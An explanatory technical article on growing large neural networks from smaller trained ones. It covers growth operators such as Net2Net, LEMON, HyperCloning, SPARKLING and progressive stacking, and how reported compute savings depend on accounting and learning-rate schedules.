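# Growing large neural networks from smaller trained ones

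## What it means to grow a network, and how savings are counted

Growing a neural network means training a small one, using its weights to build a larger one, and then training the larger one. Normally, a new network starts with random weights instead. Scott Fahlman and Christian Lebiere's cascade-correlation method was already adding units to a network during training in 1989. Methods of that period generally froze the old weights and trained only the new ones, according to *Learning to Grow Pretrained Models for Efficient Transformer Training* (Wang, Panda and colleagues, 2023). Modern methods mostly reuse the old weights and then train all of the larger network's weights.

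Two recent papers disagree about how common the practice is today. Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026), in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, describe it as largely absent from production pipelines. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), which appeared a month later, calls it increasingly common, but relies heavily on examples of upcycling, a special case in which a developer turns an ordinary trained model into a mixture of experts (a design explained below).

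AI developers periodically replace their models with larger ones, and according to Wang and colleagues, they typically train each successor from scratch. If growing each successor from a smaller trained model could save much of that compute, an automated AI researcher could train its own successors sooner. Forecasts of rapid AI progress depend partly on how long this retraining takes.

### Weights, layers, width and depth

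A network's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs, and training adjusts them. The weights are arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and passes a new list to the next. Depth is the number of layers, and width is the length of the lists, which is also the number of units in a layer.

Current language models are transformers. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a list of numbers stands for each token. Every layer has an attention step, which mixes in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each token's list on its own. Shen, Walsh and colleagues (2022), in *Staged Training for Transformer Language Models*, write the layer out roughly as follows (a normalisation before each step is left out here):

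x′ = x + Attention(x)

y = x′ + FeedForward(x′)

The "x +" at the start of each right-hand side is the residual connection, through which a layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. A new layer whose correction is zero passes x through unchanged, so a developer can grow a trained network by adding such a layer without changing any output.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimate that a standard transformer has about 12 × layers × width² parameters, not counting the tables that turn tokens into numbers. Doubling the number of layers therefore doubles this count, while doubling the width quadruples it.

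A mixture of experts complicates the count because it has far more weights than it uses on any one token. The feed-forward part of a layer consists of many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Such a network can also grow in ways that an ordinary ("dense") network cannot, by adding experts or by using more of them for each token.

### Growth operators

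A growth operator is a rule that maps the weights of a trained smaller network, the base model, to starting weights for a larger one, the grown model. Wang and colleagues write it as a function M, with Θ(large) = M(Θ(small)), where Θ denotes all of a network's weights. The rule can be as simple as copying weights, with or without added noise.

Depth growth adds layers. Bu (2025), in *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion*, shows the two usual ways to order the copied layers when a network grows from three layers to six. Stacking repeats the whole sequence, giving 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. Interposition repeats each layer in place, giving 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3.

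Width growth adds units within layers, or experts in a mixture of experts. Shen and colleagues double the width of a feed-forward layer by placing two copies of its weight matrix W along the diagonal of a matrix twice as tall and wide, with zeros elsewhere. When the layer's input is two copies of the old input, [x, x], its output is [Wx, Wx], so the next layer also receives a duplicated input. The final layer would add the two copies and produce twice the old output, so they halve its weights to make the large network compute exactly what the small one did.

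A growth step with this property is function-preserving. Shen and colleagues' depth operator is also function-preserving, because it inserts layers whose corrections start at zero. Plain stacking is not, because sending a token through the same trained layers twice gives a different answer, and the loss jumps. In *InfiX-V1* (2026), a mixture-of-experts model grown four times during its training, stacking visibly raised the loss, but it fell below its old level in fewer than 100 steps. Mallik and colleagues likewise found that strong final performance does not require a function-preserving start.

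### Counting compute

Training loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over all the tokens in the text. Most comparisons in the growth literature measure how much compute two models need to reach the same loss.

Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations. On the forward pass each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. The backward pass, which works out how to change the weights, costs about twice as much, because, as *CWM* (2025) explains in its derivation, it needs gradients for the weights and for the inputs as well. That makes six operations per weight per token:

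compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Kaplan and colleagues used this estimate, and it is still commonly used. It leaves out the computation attention uses to compare tokens, which is a small share of the total unless the text is very long relative to the network's width. For a mixture of experts, the estimate counts only the parameters active on a given token.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models to find how best to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more tokens. They concluded that model size and the number of tokens should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens (about 5.9 × 10²³ operations by the formula above). It beat Gopher, a model four times its size that had used the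 same compute on 300 billion tokens.

They also fitted a formula for the final loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the lowest loss any model can reach, since text is not fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for too little training. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains why the same ratio of training tokens to parameters works for both small and large compute budgets. The best ratio doesn't depend on the budget when the exponents α and β are equal, and their fitted values are nearly equal. With both near 0.35, the best ratio is about 20 if B is about 2.85 times A.

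### Why growing might save compute

The simplest reason is that a training step takes less compute on a small model. Bu gives the compute for a run of T steps that grows at step τ as 6B × (τ × N(small) + (T − τ) × N(large)), where B is now the number of tokens per step. If the base model is a quarter of the final size and growth comes halfway, the run uses 62.5% of the compute needed to train the large model for all T steps. But the steps on the small model save compute only if they reduce the training the large model needs. Otherwise, they add to the total.

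Hoffmann and colleagues' figures give a reason to expect that the early steps do carry over some value. They estimate that a model with 10 billion parameters should train on about 205 billion tokens, which takes 1.23 × 10²² operations. If that run stops after 1% of the compute, the model has processed about 2 billion tokens, or one for every five parameters, and its loss is high because the third term of the formula is still large. With nearly the same compute, a model with 1 billion parameters could have processed 20 billion tokens, which is the best use of that compute. The small model later falls behind because its second term never shrinks. A model of fixed size is too large for the compute used to train it until it reaches 20 tokens per parameter, and too small after that.

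Shen and colleagues built their method on this. They train the small model while its loss is falling fast, grow it when the fall slows, and continue training. On GPT-2-style models they report savings of up to 22% against a strong baseline trained from scratch. *Navigating Scaling Laws* (Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues, 2023) extends the rule to any feature that affects how much compute a training step takes. At each level of performance, the rule selects the setting that gives the most improvement per unit of compute. The paper's main experiment varied the size of the patches an image model divided its pictures into, and the model reached the same accuracy with up to 60% less compute. This is good evidence for the scheduling argument but weaker evidence for growth, because the model kept the same layers throughout and had no large block of new weights to bring into use.

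This argument assumes that the grown model starts at the base model's final loss and then improves as fast as a large model trained from scratch would from the same loss. A function-preserving step guarantees only the starting loss, so the argument could fail if the grown model then improves more slowly. Shen and colleagues treat the speed of improvement as a separate property that has to be checked by experiment. To achieve it, they also had to enlarge the optimiser's running averages of past gradients and choose the learning rate to match.

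Many developers now deliberately train far past 20 tokens per parameter because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, the result is a small model that is cheap to run. *Stacking Your Transformers* (2024) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, whose 8 billion parameters were trained on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 100 times the recommended number. In a run like that, the model is too large for its budget during roughly the first hundredth of training. It is "too small" afterwards, but its developers want it small. By the argument from compute-optimal size alone, growth should therefore save them very little. Mallik and colleagues' measurements fit that expectation, since the gains were largest at budgets under 20 tokens per parameter and shrank as training went on. Some other experiments found sizeable savings well beyond that point, which the argument cannot fully explain.

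### Three choices that change the figure

Suppose a from-scratch baseline, meaning a model of the final size trained from random weights, needs 150 units of compute to reach a certain loss. A grown model reaches the same loss with 10 units spent on the base model and 90 after the growth step. A researcher could truthfully report the savings as any of four numbers.

| | Extra compute only (90) | Total compute (100) |
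|---|---|---|
| Speed-up | 67% | 50% |
| Saving | 40% | 33% |

**Whether the base model counts.** Extra compute is what a developer uses after the growth step, while total compute also includes training the base model. Extra compute is the relevant figure if the developer downloaded the base model or had already trained it for some other purpose. If the developer trains the base model only in order to grow it, leaving out that compute is a mistake. In the example, the gap between the two figures is modest because the base model took little compute to train. If it had taken 70 units, the saving in extra compute would still be 40%, but the whole procedure would have used 7% more compute than training from scratch.

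Papers differ in whether they count the compute used to train the base model. *Stacking Your Transformers* always counts it, so 10 billion tokens on a quarter-size model count as 2.5 billion tokens on the large one. Mallik and colleagues treat the base model's compute as unknown, because outsiders often get only the finished weights. *Beyond Sunk Costs* (2025) reports both comparisons for mixture-of-experts models. Growth was clearly better on a fixed extra budget, and on a fixed total budget it was comparable or slightly better for most choices of when to grow.

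**Speed-up or saving.** *Stacking Your Transformers* defines speed-up as the baseline's compute divided by the grown model's compute, minus one. Saving is the share of the baseline's compute that is no longer needed. It equals the speed-up divided by one plus the speed-up, so a 50% speed-up is a 33% saving (0.5/1.5) and a 100% speed-up is a 50% saving. Speed-up has no upper limit and is always the larger figure for the same result.

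**Where each model is in its learning-rate schedule.** A model partway through its schedule has a higher loss than it could have reached with the same compute. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and developers vary it over a run. After a short warmup, a cosine schedule lowers it along a cosine curve to nearly zero. A warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule holds it constant for most of the run and lowers it only at the end, typically over the last 20% or so (Dremov, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*). Under WSD, the loss stays fairly high during the constant stretch because large steps keep moving the weights around near a good solution, and it drops sharply once smaller steps let them settle.

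Suppose the baseline in the example had a cosine schedule 150 units long, while the grown model's schedule ended at 100. At 100 units, the grown model's learning rate has fully decayed, but the baseline's is still a quarter of its peak. The baseline matches the grown model's loss only near the end of its own schedule, so the researcher reports a 50% speed-up. Yet a baseline with a schedule of 110 units might have reached the same loss, in which case most of the speed-up would be due to the schedule. In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) found comparisons of this kind in several published evaluations, including the one for layer stacking, which they re-tested. To avoid the problem, they fix a budget, let each model's learning rate decay fully within it, and compare the models only at the end.

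Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a tenfold increase in compute budget calls for a model 5.5 times larger but only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute this conclusion partly to the same error of reading losses in the middle of long schedules, which made short training runs look worse than they were.

A warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule makes the problem easier to manage. A cosine schedule needs its end point fixed in advance, and a base model that has finished one must have its learning rate raised again before it can train much further. *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (2026) associates raising it with loss spikes and unlearning. A developer can avoid most of this by growing the model while the WSD learning rate is constant, and can later branch off a decay from any point to see how a finished model would perform. Comparing two models' losses before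 the decay is only a proxy for comparing the finished models, because the losses may fall by different amounts when the learning rate comes down.

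## Net2Net and the problem of identical copies

*Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) introduced function-preserving growth for image-recognition networks at Google. Developers usually train many versions of a model, each meant to improve on the last, and training one version of a large network could take a week or even a month. Chen and colleagues wanted to start each new version from the best one so far. Cascade-correlation and similar methods froze the old weights because the new units started with random connections and made the network worse until they adapted. Function-preserving growth avoids this initial decline, so a developer can safely train all of the weights from the start.

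### Widening a layer

To widen a hidden layer from n units to q, Net2Net keeps the n old units and adds q − n copies. It picks an old unit at random for each new one, possibly the same one more than once. The copy takes the original's incoming weights, so the two always produce the same output. The next layer would then receive that output two or more times, so Net2Net divides the outgoing weights by the number of units that share them.

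In symbols, let g(j) be the old unit that unit j of the wide layer copies, with g(j) = j for the first n units. Let c(j) be the number of units in the wide layer that copy g(j), including the original. With W for the old weights and U for the new ones:

U_in[k, j] = W_in[k, g(j)]

U_out[j, h] = W_out[g(j), h] / c(j)

Here k runs over the units of the layer before and h over the units of the layer after.

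Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. The hidden units use the ReLU activation function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5x₂)

y = 2h₁ + 4h₂

For the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2, the hidden units give 3 and 1, and the output is 6 + 4 = 10. Now widen the hidden layer to three units by copying h₂. The new unit h₃ has incoming weights 2 and −0.5, like its original, and the outgoing weight of 4 becomes two weights of 2:

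y = 2h₁ + 2h₂ + 2h₃ = 6 + 2 + 2 = 10

Since h₃ equals h₂ for every input, 2h₂ + 2h₃ always equals 4h₂, and the output never changes.

Widening a whole network also requires arranging each layer's input weights to match the order of the copies in the previous layer. Any weights that belong to a single unit, such as the scale in a normalisation step, must go to that unit's copies too. In *Scaling Smart* (2024), Samragh, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple worked out these rules for current language models and called the method HyperCloning. To double the width, it replaces each weight matrix W with a two-by-two grid of blocks, each equal to W/2. When the input is [x, x], each half of the output is Wx/2 + Wx/2 = Wx, so the next layer also receives two copies.

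### Adding a layer

Chen and colleagues deepen a network by inserting a layer whose weight matrix is the identity, so multiplying by it leaves the input unchanged. But the layer also applies its activation function φ, which turns an output φ(v) from the layer below into φ(φ(v)). The insertion therefore preserves the network's function only if φ(φ(v)) = φ(v) for every v.

ReLU meets this condition because its first application leaves no negative numbers for the second to change. The sigmoid function, which squeezes every number into the range from 0 to 1, does not meet it, since it turns 0 into 0.5 and 0.5 into about 0.62. Painter (2024), in *Towards a More Complete Theory of Function Preserving Transforms*, points out that tanh also fails. Painter avoids the problem the way Shen and colleagues' depth operator does, with a residual block whose correction starts at zero. The block's last activation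 function then only has to turn zero into zero.

### The ImageNet experiments

Chen and colleagues tested both operators on Inception, a convolutional network that classified photographs from the ImageNet collection. For the width experiment, they trained a narrow Inception with the number of channels in its modules multiplied by √0.3 (about 0.55), which left most layers with 30% of their usual weights. They then widened it to the standard size. The widened network reached roughly its final validation accuracy after about 3 million training steps, while a network of the same size trained from scratch needed about 5 million to reach the same accuracy. Training was also slower than with Net2Net when the narrow network was widened with random weights instead of copies.

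That is a 40% saving in extra compute. If the narrow network had trained for 5 million steps, at about 30% of the compute per step, the saving in total compute would have been only about 10%. The learning rates differed too. Chen and colleagues recommend starting the grown model at about a tenth of the base model's initial rate, because it is continuing an earlier training run. A lower rate brings the loss down sooner, so some of the head start may have come from the schedule.

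For the depth experiment, Net2Net started from a standard Inception model and added two more pairs of layers wherever it had a pair of convolutions. The grown model again learned much faster than the same network trained from random weights. The team then built still larger networks, one with eight extra layers in every module, and reached 78.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a record at the time. They lacked the resources to train those networks from scratch, so this result shows that growth can produce a good model but not how much compute it saved.

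Painter later compared several function-preserving operators on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, using deliberately thin networks. A network trained from scratch reached 69.9% accuracy, one widened with Net2Net reached 69.6%, and one padded with random weights reached 70.2%. The Net2Net network could not use residual connections, so its result is not strictly comparable, but function preservation wasn't needed for a good final result. OpenAI's engineers also enlarged OpenAI Five, a much bigger game-playing network, during its training.

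### Why identical copies stay identical

A weakness of Net2Net's widening step is that the copied units can receive the same gradients and so remain identical after a training step. In the three-unit example, suppose the correct output is 9 and the loss is ½(y − 9)². The derivative of the loss with respect to y is then 10 − 9 = 1. The gradient for an outgoing weight is this derivative times the unit's output, or 1 × 1 = 1 for both h₂ and h₃. The gradient for the incoming weights is the derivative times the unit's outgoing weight times the inputs, or 1 × 2 × (1, 2) = (2, 4) for both units. With a learning rate of 0.01, both outgoing weights move from 2 to 1.99, and both sets of incoming weights move from (2, −0.5) to (1.98, −0.54).

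The two units are still identical, so their gradients at the next step will be identical too, and so on for the rest of training. In general, for a hidden unit j with incoming weights w_j, outgoing weight v_j and output a_j = φ(w_j · x),

∂L/∂v_j = δ × a_j

∂L/∂w_j = δ × v_j × φ′(w_j · x) × x

where δ is the derivative of the loss L with respect to the network's output. If two units agree in w and v, everything on the right-hand side agrees as well. At any point in training, a developer could merge the pair into one unit with outgoing weight v₂ + v₃ and get the same outputs. The grown model therefore never computes anything that a network of the old width could not, and the compute spent on its extra units is wasted.

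Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this a "symmetry lock" in *SPARKLING* and show that changing the optimiser does not remove it. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, adjusts each update using running averages of past gradients. If the developer copies these averages along with the weights, or resets them all to zero, the copies still receive equal updates. Muon, a newer optimiser, orthogonalises the update for each weight matrix, which makes its different directions about equally strong. But if two halves of the update are identical before this operation, they stay identical to each other afterwards.

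The derivation assumes that nothing random happens inside the network. Dropout, which switches off random units at each training step, gives two copies different gradients, so Chen and colleagues considered exact copies acceptable when a developer uses it. Samragh and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between copied weights in their grown language models started at 1 and fell during training in most layers. In a model with 2.9 billion parameters, half of the singular values in the weight matrices they examined were zero just after growth, so the matrices used only half of their possible independent directions. By the end of training, the matrices looked much like those of a model trained from scratch. Samragh and colleagues suggest that dropout is the likely reason the copies diverged.

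So copies can separate without special treatment, but they may do so slowly, and the grown model has only a limited amount of training in which to learn to use its new units.

### Critical points of the narrow network

Older theory describes where a widened network starts. A critical point is a setting of the weights at which all gradients are zero, so gradient descent stops there. It can be a local minimum, where no small change lowers the loss, or a saddle, where some small changes lower it and others raise it.

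Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, studied networks with one hidden layer and a single output. They proved that each critical point of a network with H − 1 hidden units gives a line of critical points in a network with H units. Each point on the line comes from copying one hidden unit and splitting its outgoing weight v into λv and (1 − λ)v, where λ can be any number. The gradients for the two outgoing weights both equal the old gradient, which was zero. The gradients for the two sets of incoming weights are the old gradient multiplied by λ and by 1 − λ, so they are also zero.

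A well-trained base model is close to a critical point, and by this result its widened version is too, whether or not the split is even. It then matters whether that point is a minimum or a saddle. Fukumizu and Amari found that the line is either made up entirely of saddles or divides into stretches of local minima and stretches of saddles, depending on the data. Which of the two a point is depends on how the error changes as the copies' incoming weights move apart. When Fukumizu and Amari started training near such a minimum in one simulation with three hidden units, the error hardly changed for about 50,000 passes through the data and then dropped suddenly.

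*Embedding Principle of Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) extended the result to fully connected networks of any depth. Its embedding principle states that the loss landscape of a network contains all the critical points of every narrower network's landscape. A longer paper, *Embedding Principle* (2021), states that the same way of splitting units works for any training data, loss function and activation function.

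Zhang and colleagues also give a reason to expect growth can help. They trained a network with two hidden units to a minimum and then split one unit evenly, first into two and then into three. The original had no direction in which the loss curved downwards. The network with three hidden units had one, and the network with four had two. Splitting had turned the minimum into a saddle, from which the wider network could reduce the loss further. Exact copies can't leave the saddle, because the gradient along the direction that separates them is zero, but a tiny difference between them is enough to start the descent.

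These proofs do not cover attention layers, and they concern points where the gradient over the whole training set is zero. Language models train on a different small batch at each step and usually stop well before reaching such a point, so their gradients are rarely zero. Uneven splits could therefore work in practice, even though the theorem shows they don't move the network off a critical point.

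### Noise

Chen and colleagues addressed this by adding a little random noise to the weights of every copy except the first. The grown model then computes only approximately the same function as the base model, which they accepted so that it could use its full capacity. Some developers add noise for the same reason when they copy the experts of a mixture of experts.

Mallik and colleagues did not try to preserve the function. Their operator, shrink-zero-perturb, multiplies all the old weights by 0.4, fills the new positions with zeros and adds random noise to every weight. It consistently did better than Net2Net on GPT-2-style language models of up to 610 million parameters. At 20 training tokens per parameter, the language models widened with Net2Net did worse than even models trained from scratch once the learning rate had decayed. This comparison left out the compute used to train the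 base model, and including it would make Net2Net look even worse. Net2Net kept an advantage on simple fully connected networks, the kind that its formulas describe.

Mallik and colleagues think that copied weights make it hard for the grown model to move away from what the base model had learned. As evidence, they found that Net2Net's weight matrices used fewer independent directions than those from shrink-zero-perturb. But the advantage of their own operator over training from scratch shrank as the growth factor rose, and they recommend at most doubling the parameter count if a developer can do only one run. *Stacking Your Transformers* likewise found that width growth gave no speed-up at 1.1 billion parameters.

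### Uneven splits

A developer can also separate the copies without changing the function. *LEMON* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2023) divides the outgoing weight v unevenly into αv and βv, where α + β = 1. In the three-unit example, the weight of 4 could become 1 and 3. The output is still 6 + 1 + 3 = 10, but the gradients for the incoming weights are now (1, 2) for one copy and (3, 6) for the other, so after one step the two units respond differently to the same input.

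LEMON also removed the restriction that the grown model's width be a whole multiple of the original's. Transformers normalise each token's list of numbers by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Doubling the list by copying all of it leaves both unchanged, but going from 512 numbers to 768 means copying only half of them, which generally changes both. LEMON instead fills the extra positions with the mean of the old numbers. The mean stays the same, so the new positions become zero after subtraction. The standard deviation falls by a factor of √(512/768), and LEMON multiplies the normalisation's learned scale by the same factor to compensate.

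Wang, Su and colleagues grew an image transformer from 6 layers of width 512 to 12 layers of width 768. The grown model needed 130 passes through ImageNet to match one trained from scratch for 300, a 56.7% reduction in compute. On BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, the reductions were 25.5% and 33.2% for two base models. These figures exclude the compute used to train the smaller models. By the parameter formula in the previous section, the smaller image transformer takes about 22% as much compute per pass as the large one. If the smaller one was trained for 300 passes, the reduction in total compute is about 34%.

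Part of the saving may be due to the learning-rate schedule, since the grown model's rate decayed over 130 passes and the baseline's over 300. Wang, Su and colleagues gave the same fast schedule to other growth operators, including a version of Net2Net for transformers, and LEMON still did better. That is reasonable evidence that LEMON is the better operator, but it does not show how much growth saves over training from scratch. They also found that accuracy dropped soon after growth, while the learning rate was warming up. A lower peak rate preserved the base model's function for longer and made the drop smaller, but the final model was worse.

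### Opposite signs

Another way to keep the function exact is to add changes that cancel. In one variant of HyperCloning, Samragh and colleagues add a random matrix η to one copied block and subtract it from the block beside it, giving W/2 + η and W/2 − η. Because both blocks receive the same input x, the ηx terms cancel. Painter similarly adds new units in pairs, with identical random incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights, u and −u. Their contributions cancel at first, but the gradients for their incoming weights have opposite signs, so those weights diverge during training. In Painter's image networks, the new units learned to detect edges at new angles, whereas Net2Net's copies often kept their original's angle and changed only in colour.

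The added noise made little difference for HyperCloning. In tests on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, Samragh and colleagues compared four function-preserving ways to fill the larger matrices, and all four beat random weights. Shen and colleagues' layout, with two copies of W along the diagonal, helped least. Four blocks of W/2 did best, with or without noise, so Samragh and colleagues left the noise out.

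In their main result, grown models with 1.3 to 2.9 billion parameters reached the final accuracy of a baseline trained from scratch 2.2 to 4 times as fast, using 55% to 75% less compute. That saving excludes the compute used to train the base models, which they had downloaded. The largest grown model was trained on 250 billion tokens, but its 1-billion-parameter base model had already been trained on 2.4 trillion. By the usual estimate, training that base model took more than three times as much compute as training the grown one. The result is useful to someone who already has a small model, but it doesn't show that training a small model in order to grow it saves compute.

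### SPARKLING: copies that train differently

Yu and colleagues, at ByteDance and Peking University, compared these remedies in February 2026. Most earlier work had widened networks within the first 10% to 30% of training, which achieves little of the possible saving. Yu and colleagues widened theirs halfway through. Their base model was a mixture of experts that had 2.56 billion parameters and used 450 million of them per token. They trained it on 100 billion tokens, widened it, and trained the result on another 100 billion. In separate runs, they doubled the width inside each expert, the hidden width (the length of the list of numbers passed between layers), or both.

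Their method, SPARKLING, leaves the copies identical at the start and makes the optimiser treat them differently. It has three parts:

- It rescales the weights so that the typical size of each layer's output stays the same. If a layer receives twice as many inputs and the new ones are unrelated to the old, its output grows by a factor of about √2. If they are exact copies, it doubles, so the rule gives the same division by two as Net2Net.
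- It keeps AdamW's running averages for the old weights and sets those for the new copies to zero. The two receive the same gradients but make different updates.
- It raises the learning rate of the new weights to 1.3 times its current value over 250 steps and then lets it decay. The old weights stay on their original schedule.

The table gives the results for doubling the width inside each expert. Every model trained on 200 billion tokens, and the last column is an average over 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning.

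| Model | Final loss | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, never grown | 2.3673 | 57.26% |
| Even copies, no remedy | 2.3276 | 58.96% |
| Noise of opposite sign | 2.3256 | 58.93% |
| Uneven split, random ratios | 2.3234 | 58.34% |
| Uneven split, 1 to 2 | 2.3180 | 59.75% |
| SPARKLING | 2.3153 | 60.30% |
| Full width from scratch | 2.3096 | 59.64% |

The even copies had the worst final loss of the growth methods in the table, as the derivation predicts, but they closed about 69% of the gap in loss between the base model and the full-width model. Such a large improvement would be hard to explain if the copies had stayed exactly equal, because the grown model could then have computed only what the base architecture can. A change in the effective learning rate may account for some of the improvement. More likely, the copies separated slowly, as Samragh and colleagues observed, so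 the symmetry delayed the new units' contribution but did not prevent it.

SPARKLING closed about 90% of the gap and a simple 1-to-2 split about 85%, so a one-line change to Net2Net gives most of the benefit. LEMON's full recipe, which adds a faster learning-rate decay to the uneven split, did worse here than evenly split copies, with losses of 2.3307 and 2.3516 at two decay speeds. But Wang, Su and colleagues designed it for base models that had finished training, and the one here was only halfway through.

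Preserving the function exactly mattered little. The size of the jump in loss right after growth did not predict the final loss. With the same optimiser treatment, a variant that set the new units' incoming weights to zero reached a final loss of 2.3154, almost the same as copying.

Yu and colleagues report savings of 20% for doubling the expert width, 25% for the hidden width and 35% for both. These figures include the base model's training, unlike those for LEMON and HyperCloning. In the largest case, the whole procedure took 140 hours on 64 graphics processors, compared with 209 hours from scratch. But the comparison holds the number of tokens fixed, not the loss. The 35% therefore follows from training for half of the tokens at 450 million active parameters and the other half at 1.5 billion, regardless of the operator. The operator affects only the quality of the final model, whose loss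 was slightly higher than the from-scratch baseline's in all three cases (2.2415 against 2.2225 in the largest).

The grown models nevertheless had higher average accuracy on the 12 tests. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the models reaching a region of the loss landscape that generalises better. Much of the advantage comes from one arithmetic test, on which the grown model scored 66% and the baseline 55% in the largest case. When only the hidden width doubled, the average advantage was 0.67 percentage points with the arithmetic test and about 0.06 without it. These results only weakly support the claim of better generalisation, but they do suggest that the slightly higher loss did little harm.

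A comparison at equal total compute is more relevant to developers. In that comparison, SPARKLING reached a lower loss than training from scratch, by 0.016 when it doubled the expert width and by 0.031 on a dense model. Growing the experts in two steps, from a quarter of the final width, increased the first gap to 0.0175. Yu and colleagues do not say whether the baseline's learning rate had fully decayed when they compared the losses. If it had, this is good evidence that width growth can save total compute, at least when the width is doubled halfway through training.

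## Layer stacking for BERT and a re-test at equal budgets

Copying whole layers avoids the symmetry problem of copied units. A layer and its copy sit at different depths, so they receive different inputs and gradients and diverge from the first training step. However, the stacked network does not compute the same function as the smaller one. Gong, He and colleagues (2019) used stacking despite this drawback in *Efficient Training of BERT by Progressively Stacking*, and several later papers on growing transformers used their method as a comparison.

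### Progressive stacking

BERT-Base, the model in most of these experiments, has 12 layers and 110 million parameters. Each attention step has several parallel heads, which compute how much every token takes from every other token. Gong and colleagues trained a BERT-Base and plotted these amounts for a randomly chosen sentence. Most heads concentrated on neighbouring tokens, on the special token at the start of the text, or on both. Heads in layers 8, 10 and 12 looked much like heads in layers 2, 4 and 6.

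If upper and lower layers function similarly, a trained lower layer should be a better starting point for an upper one than random weights. A few plots are weak evidence for that, but Gong and colleagues also cited the Universal Transformer, a 2018 design that works well with the same weights at every depth.

They trained a 3-layer BERT for 50,000 steps, then stacked two copies of it into a 6-layer model and trained that for 70,000 steps. They then stacked two copies of the 6-layer model and trained the resulting 12-layer model for 280,000 steps. Each time they stacked, they reset the optimiser's running averages and left the learning rate unchanged. The from-scratch baseline had 12 layers and trained for the same total of 400,000 steps.

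On the same four graphics processors, progressive stacking took 338 hours and the baseline took 441, a saving of about 23%, with similar final validation losses. The 338 hours include training the shallow models, because the procedure starts from random weights. Multiplying layers by steps gives a saving of 18%, so most of the time saved comes from training fewer layers in the early steps.

The stacked model scored 78.4 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and the baseline scored 77.4. Google's original BERT-Base had scored 78.3 with the same architecture, so a one-point difference may mean little.

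Gong and colleagues also tried function-preserving depth growth. They added upper layers whose corrections started at zero, with and without a little noise. These models converged slowly and saved no time. After 70,000 steps, the heads in the new layers still had no meaningful attention patterns, while in stacked layers some heads had recovered the function they had before growth and others had developed new ones. The zero-initialized layers probably learned slowly because the gradient for most of their weights has to pass through a matrix that starts at zero, so those weights barely move at first.

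The timing of the growth step mattered too. Gong and colleagues saved a 3-layer model every 10,000 steps, stacked each saved version, trained the result for another 10,000 steps and compared it with a 6-layer model trained from scratch. Stacking helped if done before a certain point in training. After that, training the shallow model further gained so little that the grown model had no significant lead. That point usually came later for deeper models, but the experiment gave no way to predict it.

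### bert2BERT: starting from a finished model

In *bert2BERT*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2021) considered a developer who has a small trained BERT and wants a larger one. Their main starting model had 12 layers of width 512, and they widened it to 768, the width of BERT-Base.

bert2BERT adapts Net2Net's widening step to transformers. Widening raised the loss only from 1.67 to 1.70, whereas random weights gave a loss of 10.42. The small rise comes from the normalisation step, which LEMON later corrected for. A variant fills the new positions in each layer with weights from the layer above. This breaks the symmetry between copies, and since adjacent layers do similar work, it should do little damage. The variant started from a higher loss than plain copying but converged faster. Taking weights from the layer below gave worse results. If the larger model also needs more layers, the method stacks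 the widened ones.

The last component is a first stage of training that uses less compute. For the first 5 of 40 passes through the data, each step randomly selects the bottom 3, 6, 9 or all 12 layers and updates only the top three of those. After that, every step trains the whole model. The table gives the compute each version needed to match a BERT-Base trained from scratch.

| Method | Saving in extra compute |
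|---|---|
| Copy the weights, fill the rest at random | 12.2% |
| Net2Net-style widening | 30.4% |
| Weights from the layer above | 38.4% |
| The same, with the cheaper first stage | 45.2% |

The version that uses weights from the layer above also saved 47% on a GPT model, without the lower-compute first stage. When Chen, Yin and colleagues ran progressive stacking themselves, it saved 24.3% on BERT, close to the original result.

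But progressive stacking starts from random weights, while the bert2BERT figures exclude the base model's training. By the parameter formula, a 12-layer model of width 512 takes about 44% as much compute per pass as BERT-Base. If the base model had also trained for 40 passes, the saving in total compute would be about 1%. bert2BERT saved 23.9% with a smaller base model of 6 layers, but that saving falls to about 2% under the same assumption. The method is therefore useful to someone who already has the small model, but there is little sign that training one for the purpose would be worthwhile.

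### Staged training: a rule for when to grow

Shen and colleagues replaced trial and error with a rule based on the slope of the loss curve, meaning how much the loss falls per unit of compute. Their procedure for one growth step is as follows:

1. Train the small model until its slope flattens to a set threshold.
2. Grow the weights and the optimiser's running averages together.
3. Find the step at which a large model trained from scratch would have the same loss, and continue the large model's learning-rate schedule from there.
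4. Train until the slope reaches a final threshold, after which a larger model would make better use of the compute.

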